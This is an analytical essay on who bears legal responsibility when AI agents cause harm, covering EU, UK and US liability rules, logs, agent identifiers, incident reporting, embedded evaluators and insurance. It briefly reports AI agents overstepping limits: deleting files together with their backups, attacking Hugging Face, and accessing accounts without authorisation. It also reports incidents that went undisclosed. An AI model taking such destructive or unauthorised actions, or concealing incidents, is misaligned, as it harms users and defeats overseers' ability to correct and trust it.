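Rasmusen shows that punishing an innocent person can sometimes deter others. In one of his schemes, a team whose output falls short punishes one member at random and divides the proceeds among the rest. If the members dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, this can make them all work hard because anyone who slacks off might be the one punished, although the person chosen may have done nothing wrong. A developer that expects the public to blame foreigners does not face that risk, so this kind of deterrence does not apply to it.

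## Rules and records that make responsibility clear

When blame falls on visa holders or on a careless-looking employee, the developer has no new reason to prevent the next deletion. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by naming a liable party in advance, and companies can reduce it by keeping records of who controlled what. Either approach works best when the public knows whom to blame, and that party could have prevented the harm and can afford to pay for it. Few of the designs that governments and companies have tried or proposed do well on all three conditions.

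### Strict liability for defective software

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if it took reasonable care, a rule known as strict liability. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed that date from 9 December.

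The accounting client probably couldn't claim for his deleted accounts under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If he had instead bought an agent for his home computer, asked it to tidy his files and lost his family photographs, he could claim from the agent's maker. If a defective model from a second company caused the loss, he could also claim from that company, and either could owe him the full amount. If the maker is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. A shop also becomes liable if it can't name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of his request.

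He would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. When judging defectiveness, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale, which would make it harder for the maker of Matthias's adaptive lift to avoid liability. But a maker can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence leaves part of the responsibility gap open, although a developer could hardly use it for unwanted deletions after PocketOS.

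The rules on evidence may help victims as much as strict liability does. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant can show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

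The directive also limits how far a company can shift the cost to others. The company can't use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim, or pay the victim less because a third party was also careless. If European judges shifted blame from an AI to its user, as the American mock jurors did, the victim's compensation would stay the same. The judges could still reduce it if they blamed the victim's own carelessness.

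The directive does less to hold deployers liable. A business that only uses somebody else's agent isn't liable under it unless, for example, the business has substantially modified the agent. In the bookkeeping case, the firm set the permissions, but a victim would need to use national negligence or contract law to hold it liable.

It is too early to know how well any of this works. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, ahead of a 9 December deadline for all 27 member states. Twelve others had drafts. Finland and Sweden proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which could make the presumption easier for claimants to trigger. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, expect claimants to look for the country most favourable to them.

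### Treating an agent like an employee

Most victims can find the deployer more easily than the developer. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honour a contract that its human representative signs in its name, and Schneier would apply the same rule to AI agents. Otherwise, he writes, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI, because doing so would absolve them of mistakes.

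Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. To avoid responsibility, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website.

In June 2026 a German court went further and held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Google argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling matters for agents because many vendors tell customers to check every output. But it concerned published statements, and a court might treat an agent's actions differently.

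The ruling could also be expensive. Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on a 10% error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, and most errors harm nobody. Google can't prevent every mistake, but unlike its users, it can improve or withdraw the system.

Employer-style liability would make the accounting firm the obvious party for its client to sue. The firm chose the AI system's permissions and could have restricted them. But it couldn't have repaired the model, and a small firm might not be able to pay the damages. If the firm's contract limits what it can recover from its vendor, the developer may bear little of the cost.

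Courts would also have to decide what counts as a mistake by software. An employer generally pays for an employee's carelessness, but it is unclear what carelessness means for an AI agent. Courts could ask whether a competent human bookkeeper would have deleted the files.

If AI systems are treated like employees, the vendor could be liable as well as the deployer. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against Workday, a company that sells hiring software. So far, the court has only let the claims proceed, on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable along with the employers.

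### A named company for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closest to deciding in advance who is to blame. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must decide that it can drive itself, and the authorisation must identify the features that let it do so. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while those features are on. Insurers pay civil claims from other road users.

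This does well on all three tests. The public can learn the company's name before a crash, the company can fix the driving system, and the victim can collect from an insurer without waiting for proof of who was at fault.

The Act would not necessarily have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe. Her car was a prototype that needed constant supervision, and the immunity applies only in vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. The Act also doesn't remove the risk at handover. A person who takes control seconds before a crash may no longer have the immunity, and the case of Elish's pilots shows that sudden handovers can go badly wrong.

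Much of the scheme has not yet taken effect. Rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles will follow on 7 January 2027. The marketing restrictions could reduce the confusion about a car's abilities that featured in the Benavides trial. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

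A similar law for office agents could excuse the employee who supervises a bookkeeping agent only after somebody had certified that the agent can safely delete files without supervision. Certification would be much harder than it is for driving, which is one task with established standards, because a general-purpose agent may do a hundred different jobs in a week.

### What California and Colorado leave open

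The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops companies from blaming software, which can't pay damages, but it doesn't settle which company is responsible, so a developer, a vendor and an accounting firm can still blame one another.

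The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains, as background to the bill, that autonomous systems can behave in ways nobody foresees and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability. Yet the statute still lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, which gives them a second way to contest responsibility. A developer that can't argue that the agent did it by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted that an agent would do it, and a jury may hear little difference between the two.

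Colorado's law does address how responsibility is divided between developer and deployer. It gives consumers several rights over important automated decisions, such as asking for human review of an adverse one, but its rule that courts divide responsibility by each company's relative fault applies only to discrimination claims. The law also voids any contract that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct, though either may buy insurance. A large developer therefore can't use its bargaining power to shift that liability to a small customer. But the ban doesn't protect a deployer that used the system in a way the developer never intended, as long as the developer provided the documentation the law requires.

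The law may not take effect on 1 January 2027 as planned. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and he invited comments on a draft only in August. A legal challenge by x.AI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

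| Rule | Whom it points to | Could that party prevent the harm? | Could it pay? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Makers of the product and its components | Often, unless the deployer's settings were the problem | Usually, since each can owe the full amount | About to apply to new products |
| Employer-style liability | Deployer | It controls permissions but not the model | Large firms can, small ones may not | A few rulings, no general rule |
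| UK Act | Authorised entity | Yes, while the vehicle drives itself | Yes, mainly through insurers | Partly in force |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody in particular | Depends on whom the jury blames | Depends on whom the jury blames | In force |
| Colorado's law | Developer and deployer | Yes, if the court divides fault correctly | Each may owe only its own share | Due on 1 January 2027 |

### Whether lawsuits are enough

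Colorado and California build on lawsuits, and the Trump administration would like to rely mainly on lawsuits nationally. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Their position is reasonable because a court can look at the facts of one accident, whereas a regulator has to write rules for agents that may be obsolete within a year.

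Victims can sue only after the harm is done, and they have to know that an agent caused the loss, find out who ran it and afford a lawyer. Existing law may also not cover acts by an agent that would be crimes if a human committed them, and courts haven't settled whether the model's builder or the business using it should be liable. The Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan's draft are meant to fill this gap by making developers liable, but both are still proposals.

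Besides relying on lawsuits, the administration has turned to voluntary commitments and incident reporting. On 29 September 2026 AI executives agreed with President Trump to take voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. The group said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", in effect acknowledging that courts can't deal with incidents nobody has heard about.

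The public seems unlikely to be satisfied with companies policing themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, taken just before the September agreement, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

### Logs that show who controlled what

If the accounting client sues, the outcome will depend heavily on what the firm, its vendor and the developer recorded when the agent deleted his files. A useful log would help a court determine whether each party was obliged to prevent the loss and whether it could have. In the Path Model, obligation and capacity matter most when nobody intended the harm.

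| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The employee's exact instruction | Whether she asked for a deletion |
| The agent's permissions, and who set them | Whether the firm could have prevented it |
| The approval screen as she saw it | Whether she had a real chance to stop it |
| The model's version and recent changes | Whether the developer had altered its behaviour |
| Each action, with its time and the system it affected | Whether the agent or a backup service destroyed the last copy |

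The log should record actions and settings, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong. It should also be stored where the agent can't access it. At PocketOS, one deletion destroyed both the data and the backups, and a log on the same storage volume would have been lost too.

The EU directive gives companies a mixed incentive to keep such logs. A company that withholds a log risks the presumption that its product was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept a log avoids this risk. The victim would then have to rely on the separate presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Requiring companies to keep logs, and having courts presume a defect if they didn't, would close this gap.

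Who publishes the log matters too, because a one-sided extract could mislead the client about whom to blame, as a one-sided text might have misled Boston's transit riders.

### Identifiers that lead back to an operator

A log is of little use to someone harmed by an AI agent if they don't know whose agent it was. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward.

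An agent identifier would work like a number plate. The operator registers its agent, the agent presents a code to each website it visits, and the website saves the code. If something goes wrong, an investigator can ask the registry for the operator's name. The public would not need to see every operator's identity, as long as a court or regulator could get it.

Agent identifiers would help most with ordinary accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to be there, and they would have been very unlikely to present a valid identifier. Criminals would steal identifiers or leave them out. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to distinguish those agents from people.

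Making responsibility clear may be difficult when an AI agent acts through a customer's account. PYMNTS describes a dispute over a Perplexity shopping agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court blocked the agent because Amazon hadn't authorised its access, even though the customers had. The case is on appeal. Such an agent can also leave records that look like the customer's own actions, so a harmful purchase might appear to be the customer's fault.

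Identifiers of this kind are still a proposal, but product law offers a way to enforce them. The EU directive makes a shop liable if it can't name its supplier, and a legislature could similarly make a hosting company liable if it can't name the operator of an agent it hosts. The hosting company would then have a strong reason to ask for the operator's name before the agent does any harm.

### Incident reports and accident investigators

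Incident reports can warn other companies before they suffer the same failure. If California's allegation about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents is right, companies using similar agents did not get most of these warnings.

A reporting system for AI could protect people who report their own mistakes, as Denmark did for air traffic controllers. It would also need a deadline for reports, since the Philadelphia police objected mainly to Anthropic's delay. Each report should name the party that controlled the setting involved, so that readers don't blame whichever company they already distrusted.

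Serious accidents need an independent investigator. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from the companies involved and publishes what it finds. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have somewhat less to fear from cooperating. A similar agency for AI could have examined the parts of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded, especially the company's safeguards.

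Independent investigators may still direct attention to the wrong party. In May 2015 Amtrak train 188 derailed, killing eight people. A year later the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was a mistake by the engineer driving it, Brandon Bostian. He had lost track of where he was and sped up when he should have slowed down, probably because radio reports about another train had distracted him. He had not been drinking, taking drugs or using his phone.

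The Brookings opinion piece *After derailment, NTSB blames the engineer, not Amtrak* objects that Amtrak had installed a system that would have prevented the accident but hadn't switched it on, because the law didn't require it until the end of the year. One board member wanted to list the inactive system alongside the engineer's distraction as a primary cause, but the staff and three other members opposed this. According to the piece's paraphrase, the staff reasoned that Amtrak was doing more than other railways and didn't deserve criticism.

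The headline is a little unfair, since the board listed the lack of an active safety system as a contributing factor and had recommended such systems for more than 45 years. But as Brookings points out, nearly all the news reports led with the engineer and mentioned the safety system late or not at all. The board also recommended training engineers in multitasking, which the piece says is ineffective. Amtrak accepted legal liability and agreed to pay, so the victims had a solvent defendant even though the news coverage focused on the engineer.

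The board ranked the causes in the same way after the Tempe crash, putting the safety driver above Uber. Investigators of AI accidents could avoid this by replacing the ranking with a list of each precaution that would have prevented the harm, who could have taken it and roughly what it would have cost. In the Amtrak case, the first entry would have been a switch that the company had already paid for.

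### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Accident investigators usually arrive after the harm, but in 2026 two AI developers let outsiders in earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

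OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements could make blame more accurate. An evaluator who saw a company ignore a warning can report it later, even if the company's own account leaves it out. Managers who know this may also take the warning more seriously.

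How much the public learns from an outside assessment depends on what the developer redacts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its conclusion and reported that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated the acceleration. METR could therefore criticize Anthropic publicly, but outsiders can't check much of that criticism themselves.

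Anthropic's reason for redacting may well be sound, because publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But a company could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing email about safeguards. To reduce that suspicion, it could let the evaluator state the subject and length of every redaction, or give a government investigator the full version.

The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can ask questions and publish a judgement, which covers most of Bovens's definition of accountability, but any consequences have to come from a court, a regulator or the company's customers. OpenAI's agreed scopes are a further limit, since an evaluator that may study the model but not the managers will produce evidence about the model rather than the managers.

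### When it helps to name one person

Company managers often try to make responsibility clear by naming one person to answer for a project. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024), later published in Management Science, examines when this works. It uses a mathematical model, so its conclusions rest on assumptions rather than observed behavior.

In the model, a manager sees only whether a team succeeded, and success needs work from at least two members. She can punish a member by withholding a bonus, but she dislikes punishing someone who wasn't responsible. She therefore withholds it only if

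value of the bonus > cost to her of punishing an innocent person × chance that this member is innocent.

In a hypothetical team of four, each member's bonus is worth 1 to them, and the manager loses 3 if she punishes an innocent member. She will punish someone only if she thinks the chance that they are innocent is below one third. If the whole team is responsible, any of the four could be the one who should have organised the work, so each has at least a 75% chance of being innocent, and she punishes nobody. The members know this in advance, so nobody organises the work and the project fails.

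Now suppose the manager names one member as responsible and guarantees the other three their bonuses. Those three have no reason to organise the work, so the named member can't wait for them to do it. If the project fails, the manager knows whose fault it was and will withhold his bonus. He therefore does his part and asks the others for help, which they give because they don't like to refuse a committed colleague.

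Whether naming one team member as responsible works depends mainly on two conditions. The other members must be safe from punishment, since otherwise the manager is back to guessing among four people and the title means nothing. The named member must also be able to get help from his colleagues. The title achieves nothing if they can ignore him, and it is unnecessary if he is the only one they listen to, because he is then already responsible.

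These conditions help to distinguish an owner from a scapegoat. Suppose the accounting firm names a senior partner as the owner of its bookkeeping agent. She can change its permissions, pay for backups and tell the vendor that the firm will leave unless the agent asks before deleting. If records disappear, it is fair to ask her why. Suppose the firm instead names the employee who approves the agent's actions. That employee can do none of these things, so the title makes them a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame while others keep control.

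The UK's law on automated vehicles is similar in that it makes one company responsible, protects the person in the driver's seat and relies on the company being able to get what it needs from its suppliers. Li and Schnedler would predict trouble if prosecutors could still charge that person at will.

The public is less careful than an employee's manager to punish only the person responsible. In the collective dictator game, people punished almost as much when they couldn't tell who was responsible as when they could. Even if a firm promises its staff that only the partner will lose a bonus, an angry client may still punish the employee.

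### One liable party, several, or an insurer

Naming a single liable party can also make everyone else less careful. A modified version of the example of the developer and the self-employed bookkeeper shows how. The developer can still spend $30 on keeping copies, which prevents $50 of the $100 in expected harm. But a better approval screen now lets the bookkeeper prevent a further $20 by spending $5 to check the agent's plan. Both precautions are worth taking. Each party pays a fixed share of any loss and considers only its own costs.

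| Developer's share of the loss | Developer keeps copies? | Bookkeeper checks? | Total cost of harm and precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | No | $80 |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | $65 |
| 50% | No | Yes | $85 |
| 0% | No | Yes | $85 |

Making the developer pay for the whole loss works fairly well, but the bookkeeper then skips a cheap check. Under an even split, she does the check, but the developer doesn't keep the copies, which were worth more. Both take care only if the developer's share is between 60% and 75%, and a jury that didn't know the costs of these precautions would land in that range mostly by luck. When lawmakers don't know the right split, it may be safer to put the whole loss on the party with the most valuable precaution.

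A law can separate what the victim can claim from how the liable companies finally divide the cost. Under the EU directive, the victim can collect everything from one company, which can then try to recover part of it from others that are liable. The victim has a clear company to sue, and the other companies still expect to pay for their own defects. Contracts can undo some of this. For instance, the directive lets a manufacturer give up its right to recover from a small software supplier, which then has less reason to be careful. American states could do something similar with the joint and several liability that Nguyen and colleagues propose for careless deployers and users, although so far only mock jurors have applied it.

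Under all of these rules, the victim goes unpaid if every liable company is bankrupt. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes in such cases but doesn't require them to. Insurance is more common, and Britain relies on it for self-driving vehicles.

But insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If a policy covers the developer's whole loss for a fixed price, keeping copies costs the developer $30 and saves it nothing. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by making the developer pay part of each loss. Copies cut the chance of a $1,000 loss by five percentage points, so a developer that pays the first $700 saves $35 on average by keeping them, more than the $30 they cost. If it pays only the first $500, it saves $25 on average and has no financial reason to keep them.

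The insurer could instead charge $50 less for each job on which the developer keeps copies. It would have to check that the copies exist, and could use the same logs that a court would want. It would also need a good estimate of how often agents destroy records, which is hard to make for a product that changes every few months. If the insurer got the price about right, compulsory insurance could influence even a developer too small to fear a lawsuit. A company with $250 to lose has little reason to spend $30 to prevent a $1,000 loss, but it has a reason if the alternative is paying $50 more for the insurance it needs to stay in business.
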